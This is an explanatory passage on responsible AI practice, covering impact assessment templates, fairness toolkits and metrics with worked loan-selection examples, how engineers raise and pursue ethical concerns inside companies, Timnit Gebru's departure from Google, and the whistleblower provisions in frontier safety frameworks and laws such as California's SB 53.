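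An impact assessment works best when it covers a particular use, because the same model can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. In *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) designed a template around the intended use. They drew on the EU AI Act, the international standard ISO 42001 and a voluntary US government framework for managing AI risks. After interviewing two compliance experts, they revised the template in sessions with 14 practitioners and six other compliance experts.

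The template has five sections, which the bank might fill in as follows:

1. **Use and teams:** The bank uses predictions of missed payments to decide on consumer loans. This section also covers the data, the tests and the people responsible for the system.
2. **Risks:** The model may predict less well for part-time workers, loan officers may accept its scores without checking, and whole neighbourhoods may lose access to credit. The team rates the likelihood and severity of each risk as high, medium or low.
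3. **Mitigation:** The team gives a remedy for each group of risks.
4. **Benefits:** Applicants may get faster decisions.
5. **Governance:** The bank names who is responsible and how people can report a problem.

The three risks in the example follow the template's grouping into faults in the technology, problems in how people use it, and effects on society. Practitioners found this grouping easier than the categories in the laws and standards, under which they had to imagine the effects on organisations, individuals, groups and societies in turn.

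To test the template, Bogucka and colleagues collected answers about a meeting app from a researcher and a designer who had worked on it, then wrote the report themselves. Eight practitioners from the same company and five compliance experts compared it with a report in a generic format. They rated the new report as more complete and broader, although its alignment score was lower for the EU AI Act than for the other two frameworks. Because the participants read a finished report, the test shows that the format is informative, but not that a busy team would find more harms by filling it in or change its design afterwards.

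The choice of form can still influence what people notice. Bogucka and colleagues cite earlier studies in which students played different roles in an organisation and used one of three templates. The template's design affected which risks the students saw and whom they considered responsible. The law may also oblige the bank to do an assessment, since the EU AI Act requires one before certain organisations use high-risk systems, including systems that judge creditworthiness. A legal duty makes it more likely that the bank will do the assessment, but also that staff will produce the document only to satisfy the rule.

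### Fairness toolkits

A fairness toolkit is software that calculates fairness metrics and offers methods for reducing the differences it finds. These methods adjust the training data, change how the model learns, or alter its results afterwards. In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) studied two of the best-known toolkits. IBM's AI Fairness 360 offered more than 71 metrics and nine methods. Fairlearn, which Microsoft researchers started and volunteers now maintain, has a user guide that explains when different metrics are suitable.

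This breadth can give a false impression of coverage. IBM recommends its toolkit only for systems that allocate something or assess risk, and only where the groups to protect are well defined. Even for these systems, two common metrics can lead to opposite conclusions.

Suppose a system selects people from two groups of 100 applicants.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 25 |
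| Applicants selected | 50 | 30 |
| Qualified applicants selected | 40 | 20 |
| True positive rate (share of qualified applicants selected) | 80% | 80% |
| Selection rate (share of all applicants selected) | 50% | 30% |

The system is fair by the true positive rate, because a qualified person has the same chance of being selected in either group. But the ratio of the selection rates is 30% divided by 50%, or 0.6, which is below the common benchmark of 0.8. US agencies adopted this benchmark in 1978 as a rule of thumb for spotting possible discrimination in hiring. A ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate, though a system with a higher ratio can still be unfair.

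The metrics give different results because half of group A is qualified, but only a quarter of group B is. A perfect system would select only the 50 qualified people in A and the 25 in B. Its true positive rate would be 100% in both groups, but the ratio would fall to 0.5.

If two groups differ in the share of people who are qualified, a useful system cannot have both equal error rates and equal selection rates across them. Let *q* be the share of a group that is qualified, *t* the share of qualified people whom the system selects (the true positive rate) and *f* the share of unqualified people whom it selects (the false positive rate). The group's selection rate is *qt* + (1 − *q*)*f*. If groups A and B have the same *t* and *f*, their selection rates differ by (*q*<sub>A</sub> − *q*<sub>B</sub>)(*t* − *f*). When *q* differs between the groups, this is zero only if *t* equals *f*, which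 means that the system selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate and so does not help identify who is qualified.

### Raising the ratio to 0.8

To reach 0.8 without selecting fewer people from group A, the system has to select 40 people from group B instead of 30. The original 30 leave out five qualified people in group B, so the effect depends on how many of those five are among the extra ten.

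| Qualified people among the extra ten | Ratio of selection rates | True positive rate in group B | Share of group B's selected applicants who are qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 80% | 50% |
| Three | 0.8 | 92% | 58% |
| Five | 0.8 | 100% | 63% |

The system can meet the benchmark and keep the true positive rates equal only if all ten extra people are unqualified. If any of them are qualified, a qualified person in group B has a better chance of being selected than one in group A. The team could instead keep 30 places for group B and cut group A's to 37. Even if all 37 went to qualified people, group A's true positive rate would fall from 80% to 74%.

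A toolkit can calculate all these figures, but it can't choose between the metrics, because the choice depends on facts and judgements that are not in the data. One is whether the "qualified" labels are accurate. If they come from managers who underrated people in group B, the true positive rate reflects those mistakes, and the ratio gives a better warning. Another is what happens to unqualified people the system selects. A pupil who gets unnecessary tutoring loses little, while a borrower who can't repay may end up in serious debt. The team must decide which mistakes matter most and who should bear them, although the law sometimes settles this.

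The numbers are also imprecise because group B has only 25 qualified people, so one different decision changes its true positive rate by four percentage points. A team should not rebuild its model over a gap of that size without more data.

### Why deleting the sensitive attribute does not remove bias

Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues watched 11 practitioners, all of whom had encountered fairness problems at work, use the two toolkits for the first time. The participants built a model from Portuguese school records to decide which students needed tutoring, then had about half an hour to explore the toolkits before applying one to their own model. Some treated sex as a sensitive attribute and tried to reduce bias by removing or ignoring that attribute.

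But a model can often infer sex from other columns. Suppose that 60 of 100 women who apply to the bank work part-time, compared with 10 of 100 men, and that the bank's staff used to refuse part-time workers. A model that learns from those decisions to refuse part-time workers will refuse 60 women and 10 men, even without any record of their sex. Deleting every column that correlates with sex would remove facts that may help predict repayment.

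Deleting the attribute also doesn't remove any bias in the target. If the records understate how well women repay, the model will learn that error whichever columns it uses. If the bank has no record of applicants' sex, it can't calculate either metric from the worked example. A safer approach is to keep the attribute for testing, with restricted access, and decide separately whether the model may use it. In finance, the law limits how companies may collect and use such data, so the bank would need legal advice on both keeping the attribute and letting the model use it.

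### Other kinds of misuse

With many metrics to choose from, a team can easily find one that makes its model look fair. According to the review by Deng and colleagues, Balayn and colleagues (2023) found that many practitioners ran every metric in a toolkit without understanding what each one meant, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. In the worked example, such a team could report the equal true positive rates and leave out the ratio of 0.6. A team can guard against this by choosing its metrics and writing down its reasons before it sees the results.

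Interpretability tools can also mislead people. Common ones such as SHAP and LIME estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction, often in a chart. The review reports that Kaur and colleagues (2020) saw data scientists trust charts they did not fully understand and explain away suspicious model behaviour. Studies from 2023 to 2025 describe the same excessive trust. At the bank, a chart might correctly show that postcode strongly affects the score, but an analyst could wrongly put this down to something sensible, such as local house prices, when the model is repeating old refusals in certain areas.

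Lack of knowledge is a large part of the problem. Several studies in the review found that practitioners did not understand the differences between metrics like the two above, or between the methods for reducing bias. Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues attributed the misuse they found largely to how little time organisations allow for fairness work. Their participants wanted toolkits they could learn quickly and fit into existing code, but also wanted to learn about fairness from them. These wishes conflict, because practitioners may learn very little about which metric to use from a toolkit that takes five minutes to set up.

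### "Fair output" from generative AI

The worked example depends on a yes-or-no decision, a known correct answer and clear groups of applicants. A chatbot that advises the bank's customers may have none of these. Deng and colleagues report in their review that practitioners who work with generative AI struggle to define fair output because a model can produce so many different answers and it is often unclear whom those answers affect.

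Suppose two customers whose names suggest different ethnic backgrounds ask the chatbot how to get a mortgage. The answers will differ in wording, but they might also differ if the same customer asked twice. The team has to decide which differences count, perhaps those in the products the chatbot recommends or in how encouraging it is. Identical answers can also be unfair, since a customer with little English may need a simpler one. The chatbot may also harm people who never use it, for example by describing their ethnic group in a demeaning way.

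Teams therefore have to define fairness before they can measure it. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) proposes to make the concept precise through "fair equality of chances". Teams can also narrow the problem. If a language model only summarises applications for a loan officer, the bank can still apply ordinary fairness metrics to the officer's final decisions. For the chatbot, it could send pairs of questions that differ only in the customer's name and have reviewers compare the answers on points the team chose beforehand. This will catch only the kinds of difference the team thought to look for.

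Farsight (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) helps earlier, while a developer is still writing the prompt for an application. It works within a web-based prototyping tool and displays a warning symbol if the prompt may carry risks. Clicking the symbol opens a sidebar with relevant news articles, along with possible uses and harms generated by a language model. In a larger view, the developer can explore and assess these uses and harms and the people they involve. Someone building an English-to-French translator for tourists might realise, for example, that patients could use it to read medical instructions.

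Farsight's suggestions, like those of the story-based assessment tool, come from a language model and need checking. Farsight's advantage is that developers don't have to go looking for it. This matters because practitioners may misuse or ignore tools that do not fit their workflows and their organisation's incentives, as *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2021) notes.

### Wider use and a persistent complaint

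Practitioners seem to use tools more than they once did. In studies from before 2022, many participants had never heard of a fairness toolkit until a researcher showed them one. In studies since 2023, many already used toolkits, checklists or model cards and adapted them to their own work. Deng and colleagues cite one study in which fairness testing had become a habit for some developers, especially where their employer helped them learn the tools. The size of the increase is uncertain, because recent studies may have recruited more staff with a formal responsible AI role.

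More than 100 of the 161 papers in the review describe tools, guidelines or policies as too abstract for real projects. People make the same complaint even about tools designed to solve this problem. Hladikova and colleagues designed their tool to be concrete and added material for autonomous driving, but their survey respondents still found the language too general and wanted precise instructions and examples.

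General tools also miss problems specific to a field. A hospital may need to check how a system fits clinical guidelines, while a music service has to consider how often it recommends each artist. Standard fairness toolkits offer little help with a conversation that becomes manipulative over several turns. Only 19 of the papers proposed something for a particular field, application or stage of development. A specialised tool needs less adaptation, but fewer teams can use it, which may be why researchers and companies keep producing general ones.

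Practitioners also commonly complain that tools concentrate on a model's outputs and give less help with labelling data, exploring it or choosing what to predict. Of the 27 tools that Berman and colleagues examined closely, nine were for testing and two for formulating the problem. They chose these tools for variety, so the counts do not reliably represent the whole market, but they fit what practitioners describe.

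### Whether the tools work

Berman and colleagues read 37 publications about those 27 tools to see how people had evaluated the tools. They distinguished usability (how easily people can use a tool) from effectiveness (whether using it causes the intended change). A datasheet is usable if a team can fill it in without trouble, and effective if, for instance, it reduces misuse of the dataset.

Most of the evaluations concerned usability. Only four publications directly discussed effectiveness, and none provided strong evidence of it. One described using a workshop guide in a classroom, and another reported on a series of pilot workshops that used one. A third asserted that its guide had an impact on society, and the fourth merely acknowledged that measures of how people use a tool capture only part of what makes a project succeed.

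Evaluations of these tools often took place in conditions far from ordinary work. Participants tended to use the tools alone, although teams build AI together. Many worked with well-known public datasets on credit, income or criminal reoffending. Researchers commonly recruited people through their own networks, and some recruited only from their own company or only computer science students. Evaluators also tended to check whether a tool suited practitioners' existing habits, although many tools are meant to change those habits. A tool could therefore do very well in such a test without affecting practitioners' work.

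All three researchers worked in industry research, and some of their earlier work had helped to develop such tools. Several of the tools' critics might therefore suspect them of wanting to defend these products, which makes the researchers' own criticism more credible. Their search ended in December 2022, so it missed the recent growth in the tools' use.

Some of the newer evidence is better, but there is still very little of it. The review by Deng and colleagues includes only two controlled experiments, and in 2026 they were still calling for field tests. The sticky stories experiment had a comparison group but did not examine the products participants later built.

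Berman and colleagues recommend learning from education research, which has long tested new methods in real schools. A company could, for example, give a checklist to a randomly chosen half of its teams, then compare what the two halves changed before launch and how their systems treated different groups of people afterwards. This would be difficult because software tools and working practices keep changing during a trial. Researchers would also need to agree on how to measure improvement, and for a value like fairness they would again face the problem of choosing a metric.

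Even an effective test for bias may not lead to a fairer product. Berman and colleagues point out that a practitioner may find it easy to measure unfairness with a toolkit but hard to get the rest of the team to act on the result.

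## Raising a concern and dealing with the answer

A practitioner who finds a problem but can't get colleagues to act on it must decide how far to push. Suppose an engineer at the bank's vendor reports that the software misreads part-time workers' payslips, and the manager answers that the release can't wait. The engineer could respond in several ways, but none of them is open to everyone.

| Choice | What it needs | What it risks |
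|---|---|---|
| Ask | Someone who knows the facts | Accepting a reassuring answer that nobody has checked |
| Argue | Evidence, and a reason that matters to whoever decides | A reputation for being negative |
| Delay | Control over one's own work | Discovery, and harm that nobody discusses |
| Refuse | Savings, seniority or other projects to move to | Dismissal, or a colleague doing the work instead |
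| Escalate | An escalation path, meaning a defined route to someone who can change or stop the project | The anger of the manager whom it bypasses |
| Go outside | Evidence, legal advice and a law that applies | Legal action and a damaged career |
| Leave | Another job or enough money to wait for one | A project that continues without its critic |

### What 115 software engineers objected to

Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on. The survey was open for 87 days in 2022 and drew 115 responses, and the researchers interviewed 21 of the respondents. They recruited through Twitter, programmers' forums, a popular programming site's blog and a developers' meetup. Respondents averaged 17 years of programming experience, and most lived in North America or Europe. The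 study was not limited to AI, and only one interviewee worked for one of the biggest technology companies at the time.

Military uses were the most common concern, with 17 respondents, followed by privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). These counts don't show how common each concern is in the profession, because people with a story to tell were more likely to answer. In a separate 2024 survey, more than half of 421 developers had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, according to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026). The survey measured regret, and many of those developers may never have objected.

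The outcome of raising a concern depended heavily on how much of the business it called into question. One engineer reported a possible bug in a simulation of construction cranes. There had been several serious crane accidents, so the company investigated at once and found a data entry error. The same engineer also objected to a feature that rounded off the coordinates of houses, which could have wrongly denied people flood insurance. He suggested that the software return "maybe" for houses near a boundary, but the client told him she didn't care, and his manager threatened to fire him.

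Some concerns had no technical solution. A consultant had to build a model that found customers likely to take on debts they could not afford, and improving the code would only have made it better at finding them. An engineer at a payday lender saw no point in raising a concern about the business model, because "you're actually asking to shut down the business."

Widder and colleagues conclude that ethics programmes concentrate too much on helping practitioners spot problems, when many can already spot them but lack the power to get them fixed. The accounts support this for the people who took part, but each gives one side of a dispute from memory, and nobody asked the managers for theirs. People who never noticed a problem could not have answered the survey, so the survey doesn't show that noticing problems is easy.

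### Asking and arguing

Asking a question is usually the safest way to begin, because it lets a manager supply a missing fact. The vendor's engineer could ask how many payslips the team has checked against the originals and who would hear about mistakes. If nobody knows, the engineer has exposed a gap without accusing anyone.

Practitioners who go on to argue often put their concern in business terms. One machine learning researcher in the study by Widder and colleagues worried that a project to identify people from their faces would lead to surveillance. He told his managers that the team was too small for such a hard task, and they switched to checking whether two pictures show the same person. This worked because the safer project was also the easier one. His argument would have been weaker if the company had hired more staff.

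A manager may agree with an ethical concern and still refuse to act on it. In one case, an employer wanted an app to track workers' locations, although most had installed it on their personal phones. An engineer proposed turning the tracking off whenever workers left the site. The manager accepted that the company should not monitor people's comings and goings, but refused to approve the work because it would take too long.

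Another interviewee, who worked on software that matched people with jobs, thought the organisation was not vetting employers properly and quoted its own code of ethics to senior managers. Codes may be more useful for raising concerns like this than for changing private decisions, on which the ACM code had no detectable effect. But managers do not have to act on a quotation, and persisting can be dangerous. The same interviewee said a director responded to an ethical concern by warning them that the aid sector was small and that their career in it was pretty much over.

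### Who feels free to criticise

In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) examined what gives people a "license to critique", the sense that they are allowed to raise a criticism. The 16 participants came from three teams at two companies and from a group of activists concerned with policing and prison technology. Many other company teams were reluctant to give the researchers access because their work was sensitive.

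To get round this secrecy, each team played a card game called *What Could Go Wrong?* for an hour and a half. Players combined a technology, such as autonomous food delivery, with a person or event, such as a blind user or a plague of locusts, and discussed what might happen. In individual interviews afterwards, all but one participant compared the game with their usual discussions about AI ethics.

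Colleagues often dismissed a concern as out of scope without disputing it. One participant said that warnings about the climate impact of large language models were ignored because the team had instructions to use the models. Engineers sometimes called a possible harm an "edge case" that would never happen. The company's assessment tools also narrowed the discussion. For example, they checked whether a model used protected demographic data but covered little of its wider effects on society.

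Madaio and colleagues found that a checklist could help people who feared being labelled troublemakers, because raising an item on it looks like following procedure. But a concern that isn't on the list may then be harder to raise. At the vendor, an item about errors for different groups would help the engineer report the payslip problem, but it wouldn't help the engineer question whether the bank should judge people by their payslips.

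Who was present also affected what people said. One participant would not discuss worker exploitation or the monitoring software on company laptops in front of managers. Another talked about privacy and fairness with the whole team but about job losses with only a few colleagues. A woman whom others had called "too negative at work" had started to voice disagreement only on the issues she felt most strongly about. A woman without an engineering background doubted her own judgement when she disagreed with an engineer who had been there for 20 years. Widder (2024) argues in *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor* that AI ethics gives numbers so much authority that people's lived experience seems a less legitimate contribution.

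A manager's presence doesn't always silence people. One team played with its manager there, and its members said they did not hold back. But they did ethics work for a living, so criticism was part of their job. In most teams, a manager should not take silence for agreement and could learn more by collecting written concerns before a meeting.

The researchers thought the game was unlikely to change products directly, but it could show players which colleagues shared their worries. The study can identify influences on who speaks up, but it had too few participants to measure them. All four groups also had experience discussing AI ethics together, so people in other teams may find it harder to speak up.

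### Designers' soft resistance

Some practitioners try to change a company without openly confronting it. In *Tactics of Soft Resistance in User Experience Professionals' Values Work*, Wong (2021) interviewed people at large American technology companies who study users and design what users see, and observed their professional meetups. These practitioners used three kinds of tactics: making room for designers to work on values, showing other staff why values mattered to them, and changing the company's procedures.

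Wong's earlier dissertation, *Values by Design Imaginaries* (2020), describes several of these tactics. Designers expressed values as metrics, recruited more varied people for user research and chose carefully how to present the results. They also cited the company's own stated values to justify new kinds of work. Because this looked like ordinary work, they could question the company's priorities without seeming to oppose it.

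A designer at the vendor might present the payslip error as a threat to sales and add part-time workers to the next round of user tests, without calling the product unfair. This could get the error fixed quickly, but the designer has then accepted revenue as the test of whether to fix it. If the bank turns out not to want part-time workers as customers, the same argument is a reason to leave the error alone.

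Wong calls such resistance "soft" because it relies on the industry's own ways of thinking, but argues that it can still bring about change. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) applies the idea to AI ethics staff, who also use business-friendly arguments and sometimes get products changed. It warns against relying on their efforts without strong regulation.

### Delaying, refusing and leaving

People can refuse work without saying so, for example by delaying it. In the 2023 study by Widder and colleagues, an engineer who had to build a system for getting past spam filters deliberately made a poor one, and another only pretended to complete the task. Engineers did this when they felt unable to change the decision. Hidden refusal needs nobody's permission, but the employer never hears the objection and so can't answer it or learn from it.

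Refusing openly takes more power. Some engineers moved to another project, which was easier for senior staff and at organisations with plenty of other work. One company had a policy that nobody had to work on military software. Other engineers threatened to quit. One engineer feared that a rushed update to hospital software would endanger patients. He refused to make the update and told his manager to discipline or fire him. Management reconsidered whether the update was necessary.

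Whether someone can give an ultimatum like this depends on how well they could cope with losing the job. Engineers found it easier to act when they had savings, had parents who would help, or had no dependants. One no longer needed his salary because he had received life insurance money after his father died. An engineer on an American H-1B work visa is in a much weaker position, because anyone who loses a job on that visa may have to find another quickly or leave the country. People found it harder to speak up when their manager was hostile, but also when their manager was friendly. One interviewee found it easier to escalate a concern when working remotely because he felt less attached to his manager.

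A project often continues after someone leaves it. One respondent turned down a contract, saw the company hire someone else, and thought it might have been more ethical to accept the work and do it badly. In another case, the client cancelled the project after a contractor quit. Resignation seems most likely to stop a project when the person is hard to replace.

Employees have more leverage as a group, because managers can't easily replace many people at once. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) examines 150 documented collective actions by technology workers. Collective action is harder for someone with no like-minded colleagues. One of the interviewed engineers had tried to organise a union on their own.

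### Workshops on conflicts with employers

Researchers have rarely examined tension between AI practitioners' values and their organisations. Ryan and colleagues found only 17 relevant publications among more than 700 search results, and only one of these, a study by Orr and Davis, dealt exclusively with this tension.

They then analysed three online workshops from June and July 2021, each lasting three hours. The 19 participants were personal contacts of organisations in a European research project, and most worked in cybersecurity or media. In pairs, the participants described their most important professional value and an event that involved it. They also discussed an invented dispute at a new social network, where some developers wanted to use AI to target advertisements and others preferred to charge users a fee.

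Two participants had left jobs over ethical conflicts. One, at the start of their career, thought the company sold poor products to customers who didn't understand what they were buying. This participant liked the job and their colleagues but moved to a cybersecurity company, where the work seemed more useful to society. The other objected to flawed research that their employer was using. After about six months of suggesting improvements, they decided the problem was too deeply embedded in the culture to change.

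Many others described less dramatic conflicts, especially pressure to work fast at the expense of quality. One participant said this was worst for junior developers, whose managers expect them to do the work without bringing up its politics or ethics. Most participants thought companies had some responsibility to protect vulnerable users, but one thought this duty was too vague to impose.

The paper's subtitle refers to "large tech companies", but its list of participants gives their fields and nationalities without naming their employers. The workshops therefore show that practitioners may leave over such conflicts, but give little evidence about large companies specifically. For those, Ryan and colleagues rely on public cases, most famously Timnit Gebru's departure from Google.

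### Timnit Gebru's departure from Google

Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's AI ethics team together. In 2020, Gebru and several co-authors wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, including the expense and environmental impact of training them and the racist, sexist and abusive language they can learn from their data. Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove her name. She left the company in December 2020, and the two sides disagree about how.

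Google says that Gebru resigned. Jeff Dean, who led its AI work, said the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication". In a message to staff that he made public, Dean wrote that the authors had allowed only a day for internal review and had ignored relevant research, including work on reducing the problems they described. He added that Gebru had set conditions for staying and had said she would otherwise work towards a leaving date. Google did not meet the conditions and accepted what it regarded as her resignation.

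Gebru says that Google fired her. She called its reasons for rejecting the paper a smokescreen for suppressing criticism. Ryan and colleagues, who rely on press reports, describe her departure as a dismissal and give Google's version in a footnote.

The dispute is over whether setting conditions for staying amounts to resigning, and whether Google held this paper to a stricter standard because it criticised an important technology. Anyone who gives an employer an ultimatum risks having it treated as a resignation. To answer the second question, an outsider would need to compare Google's review of this paper with its reviews of others, including those favourable to its products.

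About 3,000 Google employees and some 4,000 academics and others signed a letter of protest, without success. Two years earlier, about 3,000 employees had objected to the company's development of AI for the Pentagon, and Google gave up that contract, so the number of employees who protested can't explain the difference. Ryan and colleagues ask whether the earlier protest would have succeeded without media attention, but Gebru's case also attracted plenty of it. Managers may find it easier to give up one contract than to reverse a staffing decision and accept less control over what employees publish, but two cases are too few to tell.

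### Ethical fatigue

Persisting with a concern is emotionally hard even when nobody loses a job. One engineer in the 2023 study by Widder and colleagues quit several jobs over ethical concerns and was once so distressed that he vomited in the car park before work. Another spent weeks in bed with depression after trying and failing to escalate a concern. Some participants felt less alone after finding colleagues who cared about the same issues.

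*Beyond the Algorithm*, a doctoral dissertation on AI bias dated December 2025 and posted online in June 2026, describes ethical fatigue, the exhaustion of repeatedly defending ethical aims in an organisation that gives them little weight. An AI architect said, "You get tired of bringing up fairness when every meeting ends with KPIs" (key performance indicators, the targets companies use to measure results). Women and members of racial minorities reported more strain when colleagues expected them to represent everyone the team had left out, and one participant spoke of becoming "the conscience in the room".

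The dissertation reports nine interviews, although its table of participants lists ten people. Some participants had recommended others, so they may have shared a similar outlook. Fatigue was a supplementary finding outside the three research questions, and the dissertation did not measure it or follow anyone over time. The interviews are reasonable evidence that some practitioners experience fatigue, but they do not show how many do or whether it makes them leave.

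Fatigue could still explain why concerns disappear without anyone rejecting them. If the vendor's engineer raises the payslip error at four meetings and then stops, a manager may think the problem has gone away. A company could prevent this by recording the concern and assigning someone other than the engineer to follow it up.

### What frontier companies promise people who speak up

Formal channels are supposed to make raising a concern depend less on one person's courage. Some of the companies that build the most capable models describe such channels in their frontier safety frameworks, which are their policies for managing catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, including whether staff can report problems safely ("speak-up culture").

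| Company | Speak-up score | What the company promised |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | Anonymous reports, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board if a report concerns the executive in charge of the policy |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | 90% | Defined reporting channels, anonymity and a prompt response |
| Microsoft | 75% | Existing reporting channels, with optional anonymity and protection from retaliation |
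| xAI | 75% | Whistleblower protection, including for reports to government agencies about imminent threats to public safety |
| OpenAI | 25% | A whistleblower policy, but no commitment against retaliation |

Anthropic also promised not to impose non-disparagement terms, which forbid people to criticise a company, in a way that could stop staff or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns. Most of the other companies scored 10% or lower. (The evaluation puts their number at eight, which can't be right if five of the 12 scored at least 25%.)

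These scores measure what the companies wrote down. They don't show whether a company keeps its promises, and they may miss good protections in its employment policies. The promises can also change, and Anthropic issued a new version of its policy while the evaluators were still writing. Judging whether the channels work would require evidence from people who had used them, such as how long the company took to reply and what happened to their careers.

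Many of the promises are also about breaches of the framework itself. An employee could use them to report that a company had skipped a required test of whether its model could help someone make biological weapons. They would be less suited to reporting that a product gives worse advice to some ethnic groups, because these frameworks deal with catastrophic risks.

### What whistleblower laws cover

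California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a similar focus. It requires developers of frontier models to publish information and report incidents, and forbids them to retaliate against certain employees who report a danger. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk partly by its scale, which must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

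The protection applies to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, but journalists are not on the list. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The updates are useful because an employee who hears nothing may wrongly conclude that the company has ignored the report.

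SB 53 would not protect the vendor's engineer, because the payslip software is not a frontier model and a refused loan does not count as a catastrophe under the law. An older Californian law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees of companies that do not develop frontier models if they report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law, so it could apply if the engineer suspected illegal discrimination. In the European Union, the AI Act extends a 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors and former staff as well as employees. It protects public disclosures only in limited circumstances, such as when an authority has failed to act on a person's report or the public faces imminent danger.

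These laws help least when an employer does something harmful but legal. The engineer at the payday lender had no breach to report, and Google's work for the Pentagon was lawful. In such cases, practitioners depend mostly on persuasion, collective pressure or their ability to leave.

### Management's side

Companies have legitimate reasons to restrict what employees disclose. Internal documents may contain customers' personal data or describe security flaws that an attacker could use. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, leaked thousands of internal documents in 2021 and accused the company of putting profit before users' safety. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, denied this. The public may benefit greatly from such a leak, but a company can't let each employee decide which confidential files to release. A company has a much weaker case for confidentiality when it also forbids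 staff to contact a regulator, because a regulator can examine the evidence without publishing it.

Concerns can also be mistaken. An engineer interviewed by Widder and colleagues suspected that a telecommunications product served government surveillance, based on what it did and who the main client was. The engineer may have been right, but was inferring this from incomplete information. Ryan and colleagues note that managers may better understand how a product fits into the whole, while practitioners often know more about how the technology behaves. Each may therefore have facts that the other needs.

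A manager loses some time investigating a concern that turns out to be mistaken, but punishing the person who raised it would teach everyone else to keep quiet. SB 53 and the EU directive protect people who had reasonable grounds for a report, even if it turns out to be wrong. Managers can use the same standard. The vendor's manager could have someone compare 200 payslips with the extracted incomes, then tell the engineer the result.

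People who have the same facts may still disagree, and somebody has to decide. The workshop participants disagreed about the social network's advertising, so no decision could have satisfied all of them. Ryan and colleagues warn that practitioners who act only on their own morals may build in priorities that society doesn't share. Their warning is a strong argument against secretly delaying work. The engineer who sabotaged the spam system may have done some good, but another engineer could use the same method to undermine a safety feature, and nobody could examine either engineer's reasons.

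A person with the authority to decide can still decide badly, especially if they gain from a launch. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI's leaders can make decisions without involving the company's safety advisory group, and at Anthropic the chief executive and the executive responsible for safety policy make the final decision. Under such arrangements, staff need to know at least who made the decision and why. For the payslip error, the manager could write down the evidence, the reason for releasing the software anyway, and the error rate at which the company would withdraw it. The engineer might still disagree, but would know what evidence could lead the company to reconsider, and could take the written reasons to someone more senior.

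## Giving the work authority, time and money

Whether a principle affects a decision depends partly on the authority, time and money an organisation gives its staff. Suppose the manager at the bank's vendor agrees to have someone compare 200 payslips with the extracted incomes. At three minutes each, this takes ten hours, and correcting the error it reveals might take weeks. If every engineer is busy and the release date is fixed, the manager can accept the concern and still do nothing about it.

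Six conditions come up repeatedly in research on practitioners.

| Condition | What it would mean at the vendor | What tends to happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| An owner | One named person answers for errors that affect some groups more than others | Everyone assumes that somebody else is checking |
| Staff | Somebody has the skills to test the software on different payslip formats | An engineer does it on top of a full-time job |
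| Time | The release plan includes the test and a period for fixing what it finds | The results arrive too late to change anything |
| Incentives | The manager's targets include error rates as well as the release date | A manager who delays the release gets a worse appraisal |
| An escalation path | The engineer can take the problem to someone above the manager | The concern goes no further than the manager |
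| Power to delay | That person can hold back the release until the error rate falls | Staff give advice and the release goes ahead |

The conditions depend on one another. An owner who can't delay anything is blamed for results they can't control, and a manager whose bonus depends on the launch date is unlikely to delay the launch, even with the power to do so. The evidence isn't enough to rank the six conditions, because it comes mostly from interviews with people who do this work, and they will notice the conditions they lack more readily than those they have.

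### How the work loses to other priorities

More than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed mention that companies often give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. That count doesn't measure how common the problem is among companies, but the complaint appears in studies from both 2019 and 2025, even though companies created many specialist jobs in between.

Responsible AI teams often have far too few people. They particularly lack designers, policy specialists and staff who work with users, and people in these roles may have little job security. Companies tend to assign engineers and data scientists to the main models first, which leaves few people with the technical skills to test for fairness. Even senior staff who work on responsible AI often direct new hiring towards products.

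Product teams usually set the schedule and the budget as well. Practitioners interviewed by Lancaster and colleagues (2024) and by Smith and colleagues (2025) said they had time for only superficial bias tests. Two other studies in the review describe failed attempts to bring in outside experts to evaluate a model. The internal teams wanted the experts' help, but the budget was too small and the experts were not available when needed.

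These shortages can drive people away, which makes the shortages worse. Practitioners told researchers that colleagues avoided responsible AI and chose projects with more resources. The people who stayed then took on tasks outside their roles, which the review identifies as a major cause of burnout. This burnout differs from the ethical fatigue of repeating an argument that nobody accepts, because it can exhaust people even when their colleagues fully agree with them.

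A formal requirement isn't enough on its own. In a few studies of finance, healthcare and human resources, where privacy and discrimination laws already apply, organisations often made fairness testing compulsory but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. Asking who did the last test, how many days they had, and what the team changed afterwards is therefore more informative than asking whether a company requires fairness tests.

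### Start-ups

Start-ups find it harder than large companies to support this work. In one of the studies in the review, Crockett and colleagues (2021) found that people in small businesses understood why they should check their models for bias and make them explainable. But they were under pressure to survive and release products quickly, and they had no specialist team. If a company has eight employees and enough money for six months, giving one of them a month for fairness testing takes a noticeable share of its resources.

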